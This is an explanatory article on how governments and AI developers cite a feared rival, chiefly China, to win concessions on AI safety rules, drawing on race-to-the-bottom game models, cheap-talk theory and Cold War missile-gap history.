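# How governments and AI developers invoke a feared rival to win concessions on safety rules

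## Who asks whom for what, and which rival they name

Governments and AI companies often oppose a safety rule by arguing that if they accept it, a rival will carry on without it and win. US President Donald Trump made this argument in a November 2026 interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes*, when asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He replied that the risks were manageable and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, but he did not want regulations that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* quotes another remark from the interview: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." The remarks come from CBS News' *Read the full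 transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, published on November 8, 2026, five days after Trump's party lost the midterm elections.

China is the rival in this exchange. A rival is the state or company that a speaker warns will succeed if a rule is kept. Trump's "guardrails" are safety rules, which are binding or declared limits on building, testing, releasing or using AI. They can be laws, executive orders, contract terms or a company's own policies. A concession is a safety rule that one party gives up, weakens, delays or accepts because another party urges it to. Trump would make a concession to the Democrats if he signed a safeguards bill that he would rather not have, and they would make one if they weakened the bill because he had warned them about China. Trump fears losing the lead, which is how far one party's AI capability is ahead of another's, usually stated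 in months. He says that the United States leads "by a lot", but PolitiFact found industry leaders and experts who put Chinese models only a few months behind.

### The rules at stake in late 2026

The companies at the center of the dispute are frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Congress has passed no comprehensive law for them, so the binding American rules come mostly from the states. California and New York have laws on frontier developers, and Utah state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a similar bill. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the bill would require companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that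 puts a general-purpose model on the market must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Developers also publish safety commitments, which are rules they set for themselves. These typically name dangerous abilities to test for, and the safeguards that must be in place before the company trains or releases a model that has them. Most recently, in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

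Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law that relies on notices, and the privacy group EPIC complains that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Trump administration wants federal law to override state AI laws, known as preemption, but has so far pursued this without a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers whose training runs exceed 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill's fate now depends on the next Congress, where Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They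 expect that the states may move faster than either chamber. From January, a president who cites fear of China to seek lighter AI rules will have to persuade a Congress controlled by the opposing party.

### Four directions of request

Developers have asked governments for lighter regulation by warning about China. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of user data, the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that if it restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" with different regulatory regimes, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centers and looser copyright rules for training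 data. Woodhouse's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* quotes the passage on state law, in which OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government to neutralize the "potential PRC benefit" (People's Republic of China) from state rules it considered too burdensome.

A government can ask a developer to drop its usage limits, the contract or policy terms that forbid certain uses of its models. Many developers set such limits, and armed forces may want the forbidden uses. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US secretary of defense, called on technology companies to work with the military on AI and warned them of China's ambitions. His appeal was general, but a company that forbids military work would have to change its terms to agree. Pete Hegseth, who now holds the office, has been blunter about the trade-off. In remarks that appear in Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*,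 he called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it). Hegseth was ordering AI into military systems, so his immediate audience was his own department, but a supplier that insists on more testing first would presumably hear the same argument.

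A government can ask its legislature, its states or its allies to give way. Trump has demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes and told lawmakers that China could "easily catch" the United States if they failed to create it, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*. A single standard could still be strict, but the states would have to give up their own rules. On November 19, 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, Trump told the other leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) connects the speech with his repeated warning that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. APEC's members include American allies such as Japan and Australia, some of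 which might otherwise favor common rules.

A developer can also excuse itself from its own commitment. If a company has promised to hold a model back until it passes certain safety tests, and a competitor releases a comparable model without them, the company may release early and say that its restraint would have protected nobody. This is the easiest of these concessions to obtain, because no legislature has to vote and no customer has to sign. Some developers plan for this with a competitor clause, a passage in a safety policy that makes a commitment depend on what other developers do. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees in September 2026 that the firm was considering slowing development and hoped its rivals would do the same. A company that slows down in that hope can likewise use its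 rivals as an excuse to speed up again if they don't follow, though Altman was not excusing anything at that point.

### Which rival

In American debates the rival is usually China. Chinese officials can name the United States in turn. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), published the week before Trump received the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington, describes two governments that each see the other as the problem. The rival can also be a competing company, as it was for Altman, or an unnamed developer described only as less careful. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the best way to slow the industry was to regulate all US frontier companies, because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

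The argument's conclusion depends a good deal on which rival the speaker names. A federal law binds every American developer, so someone who fears a careless American competitor has a reason to want one, and Amodei draws that conclusion. The same law does not restrict what a laboratory in Hangzhou trains, so a speaker who names China can present it as a loss with no offsetting gain, at least until the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement. Amodei fears China as well, but there he asks for more restriction, in the form of tighter controls on chip exports. When a speaker leaves the rival developer unnamed, nobody can check how careless it is, and the developer cannot dispute the description.

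### Sincere, mistaken and opportunistic warnings

A warning about a rival is sincere if the speaker believes it and has reasonable grounds for it. It is mistaken if the speaker believes it but it is false. It is opportunistic if the speaker uses it to gain something and would do so whether or not it were true. These categories are not sharply separated, because an opportunist may happen to be right, and a person with money at stake may sincerely believe the warning. Threat inflation, which means presenting an adversary as more dangerous than the available evidence supports, can come from honest error or from calculation.

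In 2017, Altman made what looks like an opportunistic request for money. He told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, though this is one official's interpretation of Altman's motive. Leopold Aschenbrenner's motive is harder to judge. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that the free world's survival depended on beating China to advanced AI. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers.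 He could have done this to profit from the fear or because he believed his own forecast.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026), a scholar of international relations and technology grants that a Chinese lead would be an alarming setback for the United States. But the scholar argues that slower American development would slow China's advances too, and that an unregulated industry threatens American security more than a surge in Chinese capability does. If the scholar is right, Trump's warning is mistaken, however firmly he believes it. The warning is a prediction about what would happen under a rule, so nobody can observe the result while the rule is not in force, and people can keep repeating the warning whether or not they believe it.

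Accusations of bad faith do not help much in judging these claims, since all sides make them. In September 2026 Trump said that critics of AI were waging a "sick conspiracy" that served Chinese interests. Vice President JD Vance, noting that frontier companies were themselves begging for regulation, said it felt "a little bit to me like a bit of a Trojan horse". A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering". Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* reports all three remarks. Those who study talk of an AI race have backers too. Transformer, which concludes that the story of the race is overstated, discloses that its main funder is a foundation that also funded think tanks behind the Biden administration's China policy. Such an interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not settle whether the claim is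 true.

A government's public statements can also differ from what it is doing. In September Trump told a technology conference that the fear of AI taking over was "a hoax". Later that month the United States and China held talks on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries were discussing what he had rejected in public. By November, with Democrats about to control Congress, he did not mind guardrails. He may have changed his mind or adjusted to the people he would have to bargain with.

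A better test is whether a speaker stands by the warning when it supports a policy he would otherwise dislike. Woodhouse applies it to David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser. Sacks has said that China is only three to six months behind and that regulation would throw away the American lead, yet he wants Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to be free to sell China all but its latest generation. These positions seem inconsistent to Woodhouse. Sacks argues that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips than if China has every incentive to build its own. Whether that argument is good depends on how fast China could replace those chips, which can't be determined by examining Sacks's motives.

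## Why a close and feared rival lowers the level of safety a developer chooses

A developer that takes fewer precautions can often build faster, and if it fears a rival, it may decide that the extra speed is worth the extra danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a developer would give up in such a race. The model is far simpler than any real contest between companies or governments, but a reader can follow every step and see how the result depends on how close the rival is and how much the developer dreads its victory. Later researchers changed the assumptions and found some races that leave safety intact.

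### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions affect these probabilities, because the other teams never finish.

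Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's victory would be. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Capability and safety share one scale, so the lead is measured on that scale rather than in months. A lead of 0.2 means that the trailing team could catch up by giving up a fifth of the full range of precautions while the leader kept all of its own.

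Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the trailing team can do one of two things:

- It can stay behind. The leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to the trailing team.
- It can undercut the leader by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AI succeeds with that probability, so undercutting is worth almost *s* − Δ.

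Undercutting pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore be as careful as Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake. If it were more careful it would lose the race, and if it were less careful it would take on risk for nothing. It chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula with a sentence or two of explanation. Strictly, the algebra gives an upper limit on the leader's safety. A trailing team that is going to lose anyway can choose any safety level without being worse off, and if it chose a very low one, the leader would have to go lower too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, remove this ambiguity by adding luck, which gives the trailing team some chance of winning and so a reason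 to care how safe it is. Their version has only one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would change alone. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's choice in that equilibrium approaches Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. The trailing team gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind and no more than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by undercutting the leader's safety level, so it stays behind. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by undercutting, so it would overtake the leader.

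If the leader's enmity is 1 instead of 0.5, its safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. The same happens if enmity stays at 0.5 but the leader believes its lead is 0.1 instead of 0.2. With enmity of 0.2 and a believed lead of 0.2, it takes full precautions and there is no risk. An executive or official who makes a rival seem closer or worse can therefore make a developer less careful even though the rival has not changed. If the lead is really still 0.2, the leader would have stayed ahead at a safety level of 0.4, so the extra 20 percentage points of risk gain it nothing.

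Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same level of enmity. If the levels differed, only the trailing team's would matter in this derivation, because the leader is guarding against what the trailing team might do. If an American team were ahead of a Chinese one, its dislike of China would then reduce its safety only if it made the Chinese team more hostile too, or if the Americans assumed that the Chinese team felt as they did. If luck also helps decide the winner, the leader might lose, so its own fear of losing affects its choice too.

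Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be, because it is the harm of losing to the rival divided by the harm of a disaster, both measured against winning. If a government values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −9, losing is one point worse than winning and a disaster is ten points worse, so its enmity is 0.1. If both sides have this level of enmity, a lead of 0.2 is enough for full precautions. People who warn about China are therefore pushing enmity up, while people who warn about catastrophe are pushing it down.

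### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

In the full model, chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is high, teams tend to differ widely in ability and cutting corners seldom changes who wins. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

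| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Additional teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, having more teams makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

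In this model, ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them. Armstrong and colleagues discuss this result as "the curse of too much information". A team that knows everyone's capability cuts corners on safety whenever a rival is close, while a team that knows only its own does so when it is weak. A weak team wins only if every other team is also weak. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, as in the third row.

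Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer over a wider range than this. They measure luck by decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. In the 2013 model, decisiveness is infinite because the highest score always wins. When decisiveness is lower, sacrificing a little safety improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, so closely matched rivals have less reason to do it. In their plotted example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is the riskier condition only when decisiveness is above about 6 (at that level, a performance advantage of 0.1 gives a team roughly a 65% chance of winning). When decisiveness is close to zero, no team cuts corners on safety.

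The atomic bomb illustrates the change from low to high decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 that a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and spending rose steeply. The United States later tested the bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable.

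Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the missile race of the 1950s, in which the Americans had to guess at their rival's strength. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. When the United States learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The false belief in a Soviet lead probably sped up the American program. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the mistake can't account for the whole buildup. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how carefully either side built them.

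### When a rival slightly behind is the greater danger

In the 2013 model, a larger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that this does not hold when competitors can wait. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period a state either waits or deploys it. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

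If enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology that it does not yet understand, and the danger falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to have much chance, it acts more cautiously, and the danger grows if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to take a shortcut if the judges may well disqualify them, and a runner who is far behind gives up. The runner most tempted to cheat is slightly behind and cannot win otherwise. A government that slows a hostile rival without putting it out of contention might therefore make that rival more reckless.

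Enmity has a simpler effect. Whenever changing it altered the outcome in this model, more enmity raised the risk of disaster, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Whether safety always costs speed

The models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both subtract safety from capability one for one, so every precaution slows a team down. If a unit of safety instead reduces performance by only a fraction *k* of a unit, the same derivation gives a safety level of Δ/(*k* × *e*), with a maximum of 1. With the original lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and at *k* = 0.4 the leader takes full precautions. Developers would follow a safety rule that didn't slow them down at all, however close or hated the rival. The objection that a rule will hand victory to China therefore depends on how much that particular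 rule slows developers, which has to be measured.

Some safety spending may not respond to rivals at all. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which a firm pays a penalty for lacking safety data. How much each firm privately invests depends on factors such as how sensitive its profits are to its production costs, but not on what other firms privately invest, so a careless competitor gives the others no reason to become careless. However, these firms are selling products rather than racing for a single prize. They may still invest too little from the public's point of view, because a safety accident also harms people who have no say in the investment.

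Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, holds safety spending constant and treats speed itself as the danger. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that each can put into making its models more capable extends the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. Requiring every company to raise the share it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, while they keep racing, cuts the chance only to 53.6%.

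These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that racing companies devote half their computing power to capability research. The large effect of slowing down comes mainly from the assumption that safety knowledge builds up with time. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to expect something similar in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Researchers can use each generation of AI systems to study safety, but if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to do so before newer systems replace it.

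Better safety technology can also make a race more dangerous. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity set at 0.3, each deployment of a state's most powerful version has some chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is above about 20%, neither state deploys its most powerful version. If engineers reduce it to just under 17%, both states always deploy it, and the overall risk goes up. Further improvements lower the risk, because both states are already deploying the most dangerous version and cannot switch to a riskier one.

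### Whether one winner takes everything

The 2013 model assumes that the first team to finish gains a large and lasting advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review the disagreement over this assumption. Some writers think the first state to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could dominate the world. Others think countermeasures would protect a rival's nuclear deterrent, or that espionage would soon wipe out the advantage. If the loser can catch up soon, losing is less harmful, which has the same effect in the formula as lower enmity.

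Gan considers the extreme case in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately. No company can get ahead, and they all slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out. Publication also helps foreign rivals, so a government worried about China is unlikely to want it. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a narrower exchange, in which a trailing competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without enforcement because both sides do better by keeping it.

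Researchers disagree about whether fear of catastrophe can restrain competitors when the winner takes nearly everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that fear cannot restrain them if a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally. A competitor deciding whether to move first compares what it gets by leading with what it gets by following. The harm from a catastrophe reduces both by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice, however large it is.

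Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two states each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing gives maximum safety, so each state's choice changes the likelihood of catastrophe, and the harm it would cause affects that choice. If the harm is small compared with the winner's advantage, both states race, especially when they are nearly level. If it is large enough, each would pause even if the other raced. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the trailing state races to overtake it. A smaller winner's advantage and some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible both make pausing more attractive.

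The disagreement depends on whether one competitor's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. If the rival would build the same dangerous system shortly afterwards anyway, restraint achieves little and the bleaker result is the better guide. If the rival would slow down too, or if the extra time makes the technology safer, the harm a catastrophe would cause gives each side a reason to hold back. Roussel and colleagues' paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The states in their model cannot choose anything between a complete pause and a 15% risk, whereas most proposed safety rules lie in between.

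### Whether the contest happens only once

Companies release new models every few months and can respond to their competitors. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if this risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they hold back out of self-interest, even without a law or a promise to do so.

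At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A warning that the rival will never slow down could therefore help cause a race, even if the rival would have been willing to hold back.

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. When firms choose repeatedly, each can use that knowledge to check that the other is still holding back. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help if competitors have time to respond and some reason to cooperate.

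In Gan's model, when only one company adopts the pace that a common rule would set, its competitors slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that the rule would bring. Each company in the model also races harder when there are more competitors.

These models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzes the choices of 338 people who played such a game in pairs. Players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end of the game, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

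The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but the opponent's last move did. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though that result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

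The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas the AI disasters in the race models harm everyone. Even so, the players responded more clearly to a competitor's recklessness than to a change in their own risk from 60% to 90%.

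## Why warnings about a rival persuade people who cannot check them

The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could see whether their opponent had just cut corners, but a senator who hears that a Chinese laboratory is about to overtake the American ones cannot see what that laboratory is doing. She has to rely on people who know more than she does, and some of them would save money if the safety rule she is considering did not pass.

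### What the speaker risks and what the listener fears

Developers know how well their own unreleased models work, and intelligence agencies have secret information about foreign programs, but voters have none of this information. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults in which 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called the two about equal, and 33% were not sure. Experts mostly put the United States ahead because of its models, chips and capital, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 survey with a similar result. In that survey, 52% of the people who rated China's AI research put it above average or better, compared with 46% of those who rated American research.

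A developer that defeats a rule by warning that China will catch up saves the time and money it would have spent on compliance. It loses little if the warning was false. If China catches up anyway, the developer can say it was right, and if China stays behind, it can say that dropping the rule worked. The risk of embarrassment is small unless the speaker commits to a number or a date.

The listener has more to fear from one kind of mistake than from the other. Suppose she thinks the warning is true with probability *p*. If it is true and she keeps the rule, the country loses *L*. If it is false and she drops the rule, the country loses *K*, the protection that the rule would have given. Dropping the rule is the better bet when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *K*, which simplifies to

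*p* > *K*/(*K* + *L*).

If a legislator believes that losing to China would be nine times as bad as losing a safety rule, she should drop the rule once she thinks the warning is more than 10% likely to be true. The speaker therefore only has to convince her that she can't rule the warning out. She may also expect voters to punish her more for ignoring a real threat than for heeding a false one, which lowers the threshold further.

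This calculation assumes that dropping the rule would prevent the loss. If China would catch up either way, or if the rule barely slows anyone down, she gives up *K* for nothing, even if the threat is real. People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe can use the same calculation, because they are telling her that *K* is enormous. A listener who takes both warnings seriously has to compare two probabilities that she cannot measure.

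### Threat inflation and securitization

Political scientists who study threat inflation ask why public debate fails to correct exaggerated claims of danger. Chaim Kaufmann, writing in 2004 about the case for invading Iraq, stressed that the US government controlled the secret intelligence and that the presidency gave its claims authority. Critics could point to gaps in the evidence, but they could not produce better evidence. A company that keeps its test results private has a similar advantage, although it lacks a president's authority.

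In the 1990s, Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other scholars of the Copenhagen School developed securitization theory, which concerns what a warning accomplishes. In their account, a speaker with some standing declares that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience values, such as a nation, and asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The declaration succeeds only if the audience accepts it. A speaker can securitize a real danger, whereas threat inflation means claiming more than the evidence supports.

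The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay opposing AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", as quoted in Transformer. A reader who accepts this will find it hard to care whether a particular test delays a developer by two weeks or two months, although that is the question she should ask, judging by the race models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race limits what American lawmakers attempt at home and reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". That is an interpretation of the political record, and some of those initiatives might have been weak without such talk.

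### When an interested party's talk can start a conflict

An obvious defense is to discount whatever an interested party says. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) describes a situation in which this defense fails. Two leaders, A and B, each choose a hawkish or a dovish action without knowing the other's choice. Each leader's payoff depends on *h*, the leader's own private cost of being hawkish, on *g*, the gain from being aggressive toward a peaceful opponent, and on *d*, the damage from being peaceful toward an aggressive one:

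| Leader's own choice | If the opponent is hawkish | If the opponent is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | −*h* | *g* − *h* |
| Dovish | −*d* | 0 |

If the opponent is hawkish with probability *p*, a leader does better by acting hawkishly when *h* is less than *g* + (*d* − *g*) × *p*. When *d* is greater than *g*, fear of the opponent makes a leader more hawkish.

Suppose *g* = 2, *d* = 8, and *h* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A leader whose *h* is below 2 is always hawkish, and one whose *h* is above 8 is always dovish. Leaders in between want to match their opponent. If nobody else speaks, each leader is hawkish when *h* is below 5. Half of all leaders are then hawkish, so each leader has a 50% chance of facing a hawk, which gives a cutoff of 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5. Both leaders choose peace 25% of the time.

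The example can be extended with an adviser in country A who wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. He knows A's cost, both leaders know what he wants, and he can only make a public statement that costs him nothing, which economists call cheap talk. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström study, he makes a provocative statement only when A is a moderate who will turn hawkish out of fear, which in the example means a cost between about 5.5 and 6.8. Leader B hears the statement, infers that A is about to be hawkish, and becomes hawkish too unless B's own cost is above 8. Leader A therefore faces an 80% chance that B will be hawkish, which makes being hawkish the better choice for any cost up to 2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8, so A does what B expected.

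The adviser does harm even when he keeps quiet. B infers from his silence that A is not one of these easily frightened moderates, most of whom would otherwise have chosen peace, so B becomes somewhat more suspicious. Across all cases in the example, the chance that both leaders choose peace falls from 25% to about 13%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of leader, including the most hawkish, would be better off if the adviser could not speak. Everyone in the model understands the adviser's motives, and A responds to his statement because B has also heard it.

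Such talk has no effect on leaders with so little or so much to lose that they would act the same way whatever the opponent did. It also has no effect if both leaders ignore every statement, which is always an equilibrium in the basic model. Ignoring a provocation is harder for a leader who would look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 presidential election partly because of his handling of the Iranian hostage crisis. They show that the equilibrium in which both leaders ignore every statement disappears when a strong reaction brings enough popularity.

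The hawkish adviser is also powerless when *g* is greater than *d*, because a leader who expects aggression then prefers to back down. Any statement that made B more hawkish would make A more dovish, and the adviser wants the opposite. A pacifist does have influence in this case, since making B bolder induces A to give way. When leaders instead respond to expected aggression with aggression, a pacifist has no influence, because he would send the same calming message whatever A's cost was, so B learns nothing from it. Provocation can also backfire on an adviser who doesn't know A's cost, particularly when tensions are low, because B may turn hawkish while A stays peaceful.

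To apply the model to AI, let A be the American government and B the Chinese one, and let the hawkish action be developing AI without a safety rule. Chinese officials can read American warnings about China. Rendall and colleagues suggest that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Transformer reports a small piece of evidence from a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai. The Trump administration had just published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

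The adviser in the model reveals information about his own leader. This explains how public alarm could make China more dangerous than it was, but only if each government races when the other does. If a government would give up instead, hawkish talk should achieve nothing. The model can't explain why a senator believes an exaggerated account of Chinese progress, because the adviser doesn't supply false figures about the rival.

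### Soviet missiles, Japanese chips and an "AGI Manhattan Project"

The "missile gap", a false belief that the Soviet Union led the United States in missiles, also shows how long a warning can last when the evidence is secret. In August 1958 the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in service in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. By June 1961 they put the force at 50 to 100 launchers. That September, with photographs from new reconnaissance satellites, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, still well above the 4 that existed.

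The 1958 figures were estimates of what Soviet industry could build, but in public debate people treated them as a forecast of what it would build. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he would not publish secret evidence to defend himself. John F. Kennedy criticized him over the gap and won the presidency in 1960. In February 1961, less than three weeks after Kennedy took office, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that no such gap existed. Kennedy may have believed his warning, but either way it had helped him win votes before McNamara corrected it.

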